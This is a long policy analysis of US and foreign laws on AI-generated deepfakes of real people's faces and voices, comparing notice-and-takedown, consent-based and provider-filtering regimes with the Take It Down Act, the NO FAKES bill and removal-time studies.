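# Takedown on Complaint or Consent in Advance: Governing AI Tools That Copy Faces and Voices

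## What is a digital replica, and when can the law step in?

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated image, video or recording of an identifiable real person who did not appear or perform as shown. Newspapers usually call it a deepfake. The term covers both fakes that software builds from scratch and genuine photographs that someone has altered. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed about a thousand public comments before adopting nearly the same definition in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), which describes a digital replica as a video, image or audio recording "digitally created or manipulated to realistically but falsely depict an individual".

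In April 2023 a song called "Heart on My Sleeve", apparently sung by Drake and The Weeknd, passed fifteen million views across social platforms. Someone had cloned their voices with AI, and neither singer knew of the song before it came out. That October the actor Tom Hanks said an advertisement for a dental plan was using an AI version of him without his consent. Students in American schools have also been making and posting fake nudes of their classmates, a practice the Copyright Office judged to be spreading.

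These cases hurt people in different ways. A cloned song competes with a singer's real work. A fake advertisement exploits an actor's reputation and may cost viewers money. A fake nude humiliates someone whose face may have no market value, which matters because the older American law on faces and voices developed around people whose faces sell things.

The term "digital replica" does not imply wrongdoing, because the Copyright Office also applies it to authorised uses. For example, the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke, used generative AI to release his first song in over a decade.

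The definition does not cover everything that calls a person to mind. A US appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement in which a robot in a blonde wig and long gown turned letters on a set like hers. Nobody would have mistaken the robot for White, so it was not a replica, and the Copyright Office advised Congress to exclude such evocations from any federal law. The advocacy group Public Knowledge raised the harder case of the "digital doppelganger", a generated face that happens to match a stranger's. In response, the office recommended holding people liable only if they actually know that the material depicts a particular person and that the person did not authorise it.

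A likeness tool is any generator or editor that can make digital replicas, whether or not anyone sells it for that purpose. Examples include a voice cloner for podcasters, the image editor inside a general chatbot, and a nudify tool, which turns a clothed photograph into a fake nude. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, may also be one. The category is broad because a general editor and a nudify tool can produce the same picture. They differ in how their makers advertise them and in whether a lawmaker can ban them without banning ordinary software too.

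### From the photograph to the feed

Until recently, making and posting a fake nude of a real person took four steps, which *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes as a pipeline. The maker found a capable tool, obtained and uploaded pictures of the target, generated the fake in private, and then separately posted it somewhere public. Other replicas follow much the same steps, though copying a voice requires a recording instead of pictures. The pipeline should also include a fifth step, spread, in which strangers save and repost the file and copies appear on sites the first uploader has never visited.

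Each step used to take the maker some effort, and Fontana and colleagues emphasize the gap between production and distribution, when the fake exists but the public has not seen it. A company that runs a generator can act before this gap opens by refusing the request, rejecting the uploaded photograph or checking the output before handing it over. A rule of consent in advance should also take effect before the public sees the fake, either before generation or, if the law concerns only publishing, before the file goes online. Takedown on complaint starts only after the fake is public and somebody has found it.

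A generator built into a social platform removes the gap between making a picture and publishing it. Fontana and colleagues studied Grok, the chatbot that X users can summon in a public thread. A user replies to a photograph already on the platform and asks for a change of clothing, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread, so nobody has a chance to intervene before it is published. The company's legal position is also less clear, because the protections that American law gives hosts, described below, concern material that users put on a service, and here the service's own software made the picture.

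### Three regimes

The approaches to governing likeness tools compared here differ most clearly in what they require and of whom, and in what happens if no one acts.

| Regime | Who must act first | Who pays for checking | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown on complaint | The person shown, who must find the replica and notify the host | The person, for the search; the host, for handling notices | The replica stays up |
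| Consent in advance | Whoever wants to make or publish the replica, who must ask | The maker or publisher, plus any tool or platform that has to verify permission | The replica remains forbidden, though it may still get made |
| Provider-side filtering | The company that runs the generator | That company, and users whose harmless requests it refuses | The tool makes whatever users request |

The last column matters most. People who never learn of a replica can't complain about it, so takedown on complaint works best for those with staff or software watching for replicas, which a record label can afford but a fifteen-year-old generally can't. Consent in advance treats silence as refusal. This protects the fifteen-year-old, but it also requires satirists and documentary makers to ask permission unless the law exempts them. Filtering doesn't require the person to act or a statute to exist,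 but it depends on a company choosing to do it or a government requiring it, and a company that chose freely can later stop.

### The rule and the checking

Arguments about replicas often mix up the legal question of whether the maker or publisher needs permission with the enforcement question of who checks and when.

Copyright is both a consent system and a takedown system. The law requires the owner's consent in advance before anyone copies a film. But when a user uploads a pirated film to a video site, US law does not require the site to ask for proof of permission, so the owner has to find the copy and complain.

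The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would take the same approach. It would give people the right to authorise replicas of themselves, but hosts would be liable only once someone had notified them. The bill cleared the Judiciary Committee in June 2026 (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

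Other pairings of rule and enforcer are possible. In Texas it is a crime to knowingly produce or distribute a sexual deepfake video of someone without that person's effective consent, so police and prosecutors enforce the consent rule. A consent registry, which records who has allowed or refused replicas of themselves, could let a tool check the same rule before generating anything. A company can also refuse to depict real people at all, even where no law requires it. The label "consent law" therefore tells a reader little about how many replicas a proposed law would stop. If nobody verifies permission, the people depicted still have to find the replicas and complain.

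A rule must also specify which act it covers, and American lawmakers have mostly chosen publication. The Copyright Office recommended liability for distributing a replica or making it available, but not for creation alone. It reasoned that a replica may be part of an artist's experiments or a consumer's private amusement, which would ordinarily be harmless. That reasoning is much easier to accept for a cloned singing voice that stays private than for a fake nude of a classmate that does. The office acknowledged that criminal laws such as the Texas one would still apply to making some sexual images.

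### What the law protects already

Copyright, the law people tend to turn to, protects works such as photographs, films and sound recordings. It does not protect a face or a voice. In its 1988 ruling on the singer Bette Midler's suit against Ford, a US appeals court wrote, "A voice is not copyrightable."

Copyright law can produce perverse results. The guide on the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* page explains that people who took a selfie likely own it and can demand its removal, while people in someone else's photograph most likely cannot. So if a student feeds a school portrait into a nudify tool, the photographer may have a copyright claim over the altered picture, but the pupil pictured does not.

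In most American states, the right of publicity protects a face by letting people control the commercial use of their identity. A federal appeals court coined the phrase in 1953, in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, when it recognised a right in "the publicity value" of a man's photograph, separate from his right to privacy. Because this is state law, the details vary widely. After a person's death, the right lasts 20 years in Virginia and 100 in Indiana. Ohio protects a face or voice only if it has commercial value. When the Copyright Office surveyed state laws in 2024, Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina had no right of publicity, and many other states applied theirs only to commercial uses. Tennessee, by contrast, had just extended its statute to simulated voices and to any unauthorised publication, commercial or not.

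People enforce the right by suing after the event. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who commented on the Copyright Office's study, thought Hanks, Drake and The Weeknd would each have a straightforward case, jurisdiction aside. The classmate would often have none, because the boy who made the picture was not selling anything. The classmate's better claim is false light, a privacy tort that covers knowingly or recklessly publicising a highly offensive falsehood about someone. It suits fake pornography well, but several states, including Florida, New York and Texas, do not recognise it. Legislators have tried to fill that gap with statutes on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a person, real or synthetic, shared without that person's consent.

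Most of these claims are against whoever made or posted the replica, who may be anonymous or out of reach. The host is easier to find, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, which shields hosts from most civil suits over that material. The shield does not cover laws "pertaining to intellectual property", so whether someone can sue the host depends largely on whether a right in one's own face counts as intellectual property or as privacy.

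Record companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told the Copyright Office that platforms had cited Section 230's liability shield when refusing to remove AI-generated replicas. The office agreed with them and recommended that the shield not apply to any federal replica right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted the shield to apply, arguing that platforms facing expensive lawsuits are likely to give in to censorious demands. Both predictions are plausible and compatible, since a platform with more to fear from lawsuits will remove more lawful material as well as more unauthorized replicas. The shield may not last. A mid-2026 analysis for the California Assembly described a pending proposal in Congress to end Section 230 over two years.

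### The 1998 template

Copyright owners have had something better since 1998, when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 512 of the Act gives hosts a safe harbour, which protects them from liability as long as they meet set conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes a "grand bargain" between the content industries and internet companies, in which hosts escape most liability for their users' copying and in return cooperate with the owners. Under *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, a host must register an agent to receive complaints and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It must act on infringement that it knows about or that is apparent from the circumstances, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it could control. It does not have to search for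 infringement.

1. **Notice.** The copyright owner writes to the host's agent, identifies the work and the infringing copy, explains where to find the copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The penalty of perjury covers only the sender's authority to act for the owner.
2. **Removal.** The host removes the material "expeditiously" and tells the uploader. The statute sets no number of hours, and regulators expect more speed from large hosts than from small ones.
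3. **Counter-notice.** An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake may send a formal objection, under penalty of perjury, with a name, address and telephone number and an agreement to answer a suit in federal court.
4. **Restoration or lawsuit.** The host puts the material back between ten and fourteen business days later, unless the complainant has gone to court in the meantime.

Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the resulting damage, including legal fees. The host never has to decide who is right. It removes material after a notice, restores it after a counter-notice, and leaves any dispute to a judge. A host that ignores a notice breaks no rule, but it gives up the safe harbour and may be held liable if the owner sues.

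Copyright's takedown system is an attractive model for a replica law because hosts already have the agents, forms and staff, but it suits replicas less well than it seems to. A copyright complaint identifies an existing work, which the host can compare with the upload. A person complaining of a replica often has no original to show, because the event never took place. She has to persuade the host that the picture is false and that she never agreed to it, and neither fact is visible in the file. The timetable also suits a film studio better than a teenager. If an uploader sends a counter-notice about a fake nude, the victim has about two weeks to file a federal lawsuit to keep the picture from going back up.

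Although the Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that parts of section 512 were not working as Congress intended, it endorsed notice and takedown for replicas. It advised against copying every element of the section, and recommended dropping the duty to act on infringement that is merely apparent from the circumstances, which had been hard to interpret. The industry disagreed about what the safe harbour should require. Warner Music Group wanted hosts to remove a replica and prevent it from being reposted. The Digital Media Association, which represents streaming services, wanted complete immunity for any service that removes the specific items in a notice, which would leave the person depicted to search for further copies.

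## How does takedown on complaint work?

Copyright owners got a takedown law in 1998. People who find fake nudes of themselves online got one in May 2025, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The Act covers only intimate images, so it does not help a singer whose voice has been cloned or an actor who appears in a fake dental advertisement. For them, Congress has only the NO FAKES bill, which the Senate has not passed. Under both texts, the process starts with a complaint to the host. Unlike the bill, the Act sets a deadline in hours and gives the uploader no right of reply.

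### The Take It Down Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it an offence to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, as the Senate Commerce Committee noted in *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The Act also puts duties on websites. Congress gave them a year to prepare, and the removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026.

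The duty falls on "covered platforms", which are websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for what their users post, such as messages, videos, images, games or audio files. A site also counts if it regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images as part of its business, even if it isn't a forum. The Act excludes email and broadband providers, as well as sites that choose their own content and treat comments as a side feature, such as most newspapers. It has no size threshold, so a forum with one volunteer moderator has the same deadline as Facebook.

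The definition of an intimate image is narrower than many victims would expect. The image has to show uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus or a female nipple, or sexual activity. A fake that puts a classmate in lingerie or a wet T-shirt probably falls outside the definition, however humiliating it is, and so would much of what X users asked Grok to do with strangers' photographs.

The person shown, or someone with authority to act for them, has to send the platform a written request containing:

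- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information to locate the image, which usually means a link
- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image went up without consent, with anything that would help the platform check this
- contact details

A removal request under the Take It Down Act doesn't have to establish that the image is fake, because the Act treats stolen and synthetic nudes alike and the platform only has to consider consent. The complainant doesn't have to swear to anything either, whereas the sender of a copyright notice must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner.

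Once a valid request arrives, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this half of the Act, says the same deadline applies to "known identical copies" (FTC, 2026). Both adjectives limit the duty. A cropped version is arguably not identical, and a second fake made from the same school photograph certainly isn't. The meaning of "known" is less clear, because a platform that never looks for copies may know of none, even if comparing uploads against digital fingerprints would reveal many. The Act requires reasonable efforts to identify copies, but it doesn't define those efforts or expressly require the platform to catch the same file when somebody uploads it again a month later.

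After that, the platform doesn't have to notify the uploader, the uploader can't file a counter-notice, and the law sets no date for restoring the image. Congress also shielded platforms from claims over images they remove in good faith, even if an image turns out to be lawful. This is a sensible tradeoff for fake nudes, because victims don't have to rush to court to keep an image down, as they would after a copyright counter-notice.

 

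The Act has no penalty for dishonest takedown requests, which harms people whose lawful pictures are falsely reported. Free-speech groups object to the Act for this reason.

A host that ignores a copyright notice only loses its safe harbour. Under the Take It Down Act, ignoring a valid request is itself a violation, with civil penalties that the FTC (2026) puts at up to $53,088 each. If a court counted every ignored request separately, a site that ignored a hundred could owe up to about $5.3 million. The people in the pictures would get none of that money and can't sue the platform under the Act, so enforcement depends on the FTC choosing to act.

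### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies to remind them of their duties. They included Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, X, Discord, the dating companies Bumble and Match Group, and the photo host SmugMug. On 19 May the FTC opened a website where people can report a platform that ignored a valid request or never set up a way to make one. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC advises victims to use that website if the platform hasn't acted after 48 hours. A report gives the agency evidence for a case but doesn't get the image removed.

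Within days of the deadline, the FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudify tools. The legal complaint in the letters was narrow. The companies appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for victims to request the removal of images on the companies' own platforms. On that theory, a nudify company could fix the violation by adding a request form and honouring it, while continuing to make fake nudes.

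The form wouldn't help most victims much. A boy who runs a classmate's photograph through the tool typically downloads the result and shares it elsewhere, so by the time she learns of it, the copy that hurts her is in a group chat or on a social network. She may never find out which tool made it. A takedown law applies to a generator only as a host, and for many of these services hosting is incidental.

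The FTC does not appear to have sued any company under the Act so far, though its investigations usually stay private until it files or settles a case. Without a judgment, nobody knows how a court would count violations or what it would accept as a reasonable effort to find copies.

In June 2026, the Justice Department seized domains that carried forged nude and sexual images of women who hadn't consented, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing a domain takes everything on the site offline at once, so the women don't each have to file a request. This method is blunter than takedown on complaint. It suits sites that exist to publish such material, but it would make no sense for a general platform where one post in a million is a fake nude.

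### What the NO FAKES bill would add

The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) counts the current bill as the fourth version in roughly three years. The bill would give everyone, famous or not, a property right in digital replicas of their own voice and appearance, which they could license under rules about length and written terms. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that platforms would have to remove unlicensed deepfakes, but omitted that a complaint has to come first. The bill expressly rules out a general duty to monitor.

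The committee replaced the original wording in June, and the version now before the U.S. Senate sorts hosts into groups. The takedown system automatically covers sites that mainly carry user uploads and music services that carry a significant amount of user-uploaded recordings. Search engines, app stores, cloud storage companies and advertising networks can opt in by registering an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. A service whose main function is distributing tools for unauthorised replicas can't use the system.

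A complaint must be signed, name the person whose face or voice is at issue, locate the material and give contact details. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the material is an unauthorised replica and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. These exceptions cover news, documentary, satire and similar uses, so the sender has to make a legal judgment that the Take It Down Act does not require. Parents can complain for their children, and a record label can complain about a replica of an artist it has under exclusive contract.

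The host must take the material down "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible for that provider", with no fixed deadline in hours. The words "for that provider" can give a small forum more time, but they also make it impossible for a victim to know whether the site is late. After removing the material, the host must take reasonable steps to tell both sides what it has done.

**Later copies.** Upload sites would also have to remove new uploads that match the digital fingerprint of the replica in the notice. This goes further than the Take It Down Act, but it covers only files uploaded after the host has processed the notice. If 20 accounts have already posted the same video, the person depicted apparently has to list all 20. The Take It Down Act has nearly the opposite gap, because it clearly covers copies already on the site but is vague about future ones.

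The bill's definition of a fingerprint also limits what the duty can catch. The host may choose its own technique, but the fingerprint must make it "effectively certain" that one file won't match a different one. The clearest example in the text is a cryptographic hash, a code that changes completely if a single pixel changes. Software that recognises near-copies would catch more but make more mistakes, and a cautious host could argue that the definition excludes it. Neither technique would match a new replica of the same person, because it is a new file.

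An uploader who objects to a removal must sign a counter-notice on paper in front of a notary, while the complainant can sign electronically from a phone. Under penalty of perjury, the uploader must state that the removal was a mistake and specify whether the material isn't a replica, is an authorised one, or falls under an exception, with a short explanation in the last case. The uploader must also agree to face a lawsuit in federal court.

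Even a valid counter-notice doesn't guarantee that the material will be restored. Under the copyright procedure, the host puts it back unless the complainant sues. Under the bill, the host does so only if it "opts to", after forwarding the counter-notice and waiting at least 14 days, and it must keep the material down if the complainant goes to court in the meantime. The safe harbour doesn't penalise a host that always declines. I expect many hosts to decline, because restoring a replica creates some legal risk and leaving it down creates almost none. The bill's sponsors could reply that users will eventually get annoyed with a site that deletes their parodies.

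**False statements.** Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice or counter-notice owes at least $25,000 to whoever is injured as a result. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This is a stronger deterrent than copyright law, which requires the injured party to prove a loss, and it should discourage politicians from reporting satire. It could also discourage private people from reporting fakes of themselves, since a careless report risks five times the $5,000 minimum award that an individual risks by posting the fake.

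**Damages.** The winner of a lawsuit would receive actual losses plus the defendant's profits or the sum below, whichever is greater.

| Who is liable | Minimum award per replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company or other body that isn't an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 |
| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |

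The penalties in the bottom row enforce the takedown rules. At $5,000 per display, 150 displays reach the $750,000 cap. A popular post could pass that number in seconds if a court treated each viewing as a display. An upload site that fails to register an agent within 90 days starts with a presumption of bad faith against it.

A host owes only actual damages if it had an objectively reasonable belief that the material wasn't a replica, for instance because the footage looked genuine. This limit doesn't apply if the host wrongly concludes that a replica was authorised or was satire, so leaving up a disputed parody is riskier than leaving up disputed real footage.

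The bill would count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so hosts couldn't use that section's immunity against replica claims. It also lets a complainant ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes the host identify the uploader, without filing a lawsuit first. The complainant needs only a copy of the notice and a sworn declaration. For someone facing an anonymous account, this may be more useful than the damages.

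### Where the bill stands

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected.

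Cruz said he was concerned about free speech. As Raw Story reported, he asked whether the bill might cover the AI-generated pictures that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like The Onion. He offered to work with Blackburn on the text, but Chris Coons, the lead Democratic sponsor, called the bill the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

Concerns about speech may not be the only reason NO FAKES has stalled. Cruz and Blackburn have been at odds since a deal to stop states from regulating AI collapsed in 2025, and an attempt to fold the bill into a larger package with a similar provision also failed. The bill could still pass by an ordinary vote if the Senate's leaders gave it floor time. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to introduce a fifth version.

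### One person, two fakes

Suppose a primary-school teacher finds two fakes of herself on the same video-sharing site. One is a nude, and the other is a video of her recommending diet pills, with a small label marking it as AI-generated.

Under the Take It Down Act, a woman depicted in a fake nude can send the site a signed request with a link to the image. The site then has 48 hours to remove it and any identical copies it knows of. She doesn't need a lawyer or proof that the picture is fake. If the site doesn't comply, she can report it to the FTC, but the Act doesn't let her collect money from the site. If the same file reappears later, she may have to send a new request.

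The Take It Down Act doesn't help the woman in the diet-pill video, because it covers only intimate images and she is clothed. She can report the video under the site's own rules on scams or impersonation, but the site can decide to leave it up. Most states would let her sue the seller for using her face commercially, but that is little help if the seller is an anonymous account run from abroad. Section 230 may block a suit against the site.

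The NO FAKES bill would change her position on the video more than on the nude. She could send a notice, and the site would have to remove the video as soon as feasible and block later uploads of the same file. The AI label would be no defence. She could use a subpoena to identify the seller, which would owe at least $25,000 if it were a company. The seller could reply with a counter-notice, but that would require visiting a notary and consenting to an American lawsuit, which a scammer is unlikely to do. If the seller did so and the site chose to restore the video, she would have at least 14 days to go to court.

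None of this would stop the seller from generating another video of her with a new script. The new video would have a different fingerprint, so she would have to find it and send another notice.

The seller might also argue that the face in the video resembles a real person by coincidence. The amended bill protects people who publish a replica whose resemblance to a real person is purely coincidental, as long as that person has no public recognition or her likeness has no commercial value. The seller could therefore use this defense against a teacher but not against Tom Hanks. A disclaimer wouldn't count as evidence that the resemblance was coincidental.

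She would do well to use both laws against the nude. The Take It Down request sets the deadline for removal, and no counter-notice can undo it. The NO FAKES notice would add the block on later uploads and the possibility of damages. The bill's satire and news exceptions do not cover replicas that depict "sexually explicit conduct". That term comes from federal law on child sexual exploitation, where it means sexual acts or lascivious display, so a plain nude might not qualify.

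### Europe, Britain and India

In the European Union, the teacher could report both fakes through the same form. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosts of all sizes since February 2024, requires them to accept notices about any illegal content. Other laws determine what is illegal, so she would have to point to one of them, such as a national law on intimate images for the nude or consumer and data protection law for the advertisement. Her notice would need to explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and her name and email address, and include a statement of good faith.

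The host must then decide in a timely, diligent and objective manner, but it has no fixed deadline. If it removes the picture, it must tell the uploader why. On all but the smallest platforms, the uploader and the teacher both have six months to challenge the decision through the platform's own complaints process, and either can take it to an independent dispute body. Platforms must suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded notices. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. European law thus protects uploaders far more than the Take It Down Act does, but it leaves victims much less certain when the picture will be removed.

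Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Sharing intimate images without consent, including synthetic ones, is a priority offence under the Act. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February 2026 ministers announced that they would add a 48-hour limit for taking down such images through the Crime and Policing Bill, but that limit may not be in force yet.

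India sets the shortest deadline. Its intermediary rules used to give platforms 24 hours to act on a person's complaint about intimate images, and amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 cut this to two hours. The same rule covers impersonation, including "artificially morphed images", so the teacher could probably invoke it against the diet-pill video as well as the nude. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its safe harbour. In two hours, a platform can check that a complaint is complete but can seldom find out whether it is true.

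## How much does takedown on complaint remove, and how fast?

The 48-hour limit in the Take It Down Act and India's two-hour limit both start when a complaint arrives. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often platforms meet either one. The available evidence is older or less direct, and comes from a 2024 experiment on X, studies of copyright notices and of victims' experiences, European removal records, and a study of three porn forums around the time Congress passed the Act. It suggests that a large platform can take a picture down within a day of a complaint if it has something to lose by ignoring the complaint, and that illegal posts have often been up for far longer than a day before anyone complains.

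### Fifty fake nudes on X

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues posted fifty fake nudes on X, reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity, and timed the removals.

Researchers used an AI model to generate pictures of five fictional women, and ran each picture through facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that it didn't match a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, with hashtags such as "#porn". They waited ten to twelve days, and X removed nothing on its own. Posing as the women, they then reported the posts from five of the accounts through X's form for non-consensual nudity, claiming to be the person in the photo. A week later they reported the posts from the other five through its copyright form, claiming to own the copyright.

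X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity during the three weeks the researchers watched, and it never replied to those reports. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts accused of copyright infringement. The five accounts reported for non-consensual nudity received no notice or suspension, although X's policy was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posted such pictures.

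The 25-to-0 result is hard to dismiss, but the experiment was smaller than it looks. X took down all the reported copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it may have made about five copyright decisions rather than 25. The posts averaged eight views, and X might have acted differently on a fake that was spreading widely. X could also have rejected the nudity reports because the form asked for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, but it would presumably have said so.

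The most likely explanation is legal. In 2024, X gave up its safe harbour and risked a lawsuit if it ignored a copyright notice, but it broke only its own rules if it ignored a nudity report. The Take It Down Act has changed that, so the same report should get better results today, though how much better depends on the FTC. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, expects politically uneven enforcement. She said in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, may face little consequence whether or not they comply.

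That makes X the most useful place to repeat the experiment, but nobody seems to have done so since the duty began. The 2024 result is easy to mistake for a new one because the University of Michigan's School of Information publicised it again on 19 May 2026, the day the duty took effect, in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, ahead of a conference that October.

Since May, people have mostly checked whether the reporting forms exist. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reviewed 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found a way to report a fake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that the major platforms had all set up a reporting mechanism, though advocates expected to need the courts to get strong compliance.

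Some of the reporting forms are hard to find or use. Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with an account, which a victim may not have. Snapchat's in-app menu had no option for deepfakes. YouTube had a dedicated form, but its report button had no matching option. Advertisements for paid services can also push the free forms down the search results. These checks did not include filing a report and timing the response.

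In a smaller test, Li and colleagues posted the same picture twice and reported one copy. The other copy stayed up, even when the same account had posted both. Repeating this test would help settle how platforms interpret the Act's duty to remove "known identical copies".

### Copyright notices beyond X

X acts on copyright notices faster than is typical of the web. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly checked about 70,000 links reported in copyright notices over intimate images to see when each page disappeared. The notices came from Lumen, a Harvard database of takedown requests. Hosts removed only about one in twenty of the linked pages within 48 hours, and the typical link was still up more than six weeks after the notice. Google dropped links from its search results sooner than hosts removed the pages.

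Performers protecting material they sell sent most of the notices. Private individuals sent a smaller share, and the sites they reported most often were small. This is a problem for any takedown law, because a small site run from abroad can ignore a copyright notice at little risk and may ignore an FTC letter too. Facebook, by contrast, has American lawyers and money the FTC can reach.

The slow removals also show that a legal duty isn't enough by itself. The same law backed copyright notices to X and to the small sites, but X acted on them because it had something to lose.

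### What complaining is like

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 American adults between April and August 2025 about trying to get intimate images of themselves removed. The main cases began between 2011 and 2024, before platforms had any duty to act within 48 hours. The cases described in most detail involved real photographs, but someone reporting a fake nude of themselves would have faced much the same forms.

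Two of the 13 participants were still filing reports when interviewed. Of the other 11, three had finished within about half a day, seven had taken between several months and three years, and one gave no figure. Finishing meant they could stop reporting, but some copies may still have been online, and some participants avoided finding out.

All three of the fast cases involved people who were under 18 at the time. Platforms treat sexual images of children far more strictly than those of adults, because they don't have to work out whether the person consented. That may be why those reports succeeded quickly, although reports by two other participants who were minors took months.

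Participants complained most often about platforms' silence and delay. One woman said Tumblr left her photograph up for two weeks, by which time people had downloaded it and posted it on other sites. She thought platforms should hide a reported picture while they reviewed it. Another participant found an Instagram account impersonating them with stolen erotic photos. The reporting form made them choose only one of impersonation, harassment and inappropriate content, although all three applied. They reported the account every day and asked ten or fifteen friends to do the same, and Instagram disabled it for three days.

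Reporting could also backfire. After a teenager reported a man on Discord who had offered her money for sexual images, the server's moderators banned her for "unsafe activity". She later left things out of a report to Reddit because she was afraid of another ban.

The Take It Down Act should help with the silence and the two-week waits. It will do less for the participant whose nudes came from a Snapchat breach and ended up on sites that exist to host such pictures. To ask Google to delist the pictures, they had to find them and submit screenshots. The links would come down, sometimes for only 24 hours, before the sites uploaded the pictures again. The participant filled in the form four to six times, roughly every two or three days. The Act's 48-hour limit would still leave them doing that, with a separate form for every site.

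The Act also would not help a woman whose pictures showed her in leggings, because such pictures fall outside its definition. She had never meant other Muslims to see them, and the shame she described came from an impersonation account showing them to that audience.

Thirteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The researchers recruited some participants through a victims' organisation, which probably brought in harder cases. But everyone they interviewed had at least started a report, so they missed people who gave up before that.

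### The weeks before a complaint

A deadline that starts when a notice is sent doesn't limit how long a post stays up before anyone reports it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the whole period from posting to removal.

The study used the EU's Digital Services Act Transparency Database, a public record of platforms' moderation decisions. Each entry gives the date someone posted the material and the date the platform acted. The study covered about 513,000 entries from 2024 in which five platforms said they had acted against material because it was illegal. It left out X because X's data looked suspicious.

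For each platform they fitted a curve in which the share of posts still up after *t* days is e^(−*t*/τ). The curve assumes that a post still online has the same chance of removal every day, and τ (tau) is then the average number of days a post lasts. The last column below is calculated from this formula.

| Platform | Removals studied | Average time online | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
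| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days |

These figures cover illegal material of every kind, and the mix differs between platforms. More than 90% of YouTube's entries concern copyright, where a studio may complain about a video that has been up for years. The closest category to fake nudes is TikTok's for non-consensual intimate images, with about 12,000 removals after an average of six days online. Fraud on TikTok, which might include fake celebrity advertisements, stayed up for 54 days on average.

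The figures are probably optimistic. The fitted curves underestimate the few posts that stay up for a very long time. The database also contains only material that a platform eventually acted on, so it omits fakes that nobody found. The sample is small and possibly unrepresentative because it excludes decisions that platforms classified as breaches of their own rules, which made up more than 99% of their moderation decisions.

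In their 2024 reports under the Digital Services Act, most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. If those figures are right, most of the weeks in the table passed before anybody had flagged the post. The time before and after a notice can't be separated exactly, because the database doesn't record when a platform first heard about a post, and a few very slow cases can raise an average without changing the median.

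For lawmakers, the delay before a victim finds a fake can matter more than the time a platform takes to remove it. Suppose a fake stays on Facebook for 31 days, 30 before the victim finds it and one while Facebook handles her notice. Cutting the handling time from a day to India's two hours would reduce its time online by about 3%. Finding it a week earlier would reduce that time by 23%.

Truong and colleagues then simulated how these delays affect an audience. They built a network of about 10,000 accounts from real Twitter follower data and let simulated users post and reshare messages, a small fraction of which were illegal. At each step the program removed some of the illegal posts, at a rate set to match a chosen average delay. The researchers compared the results with runs without removal.

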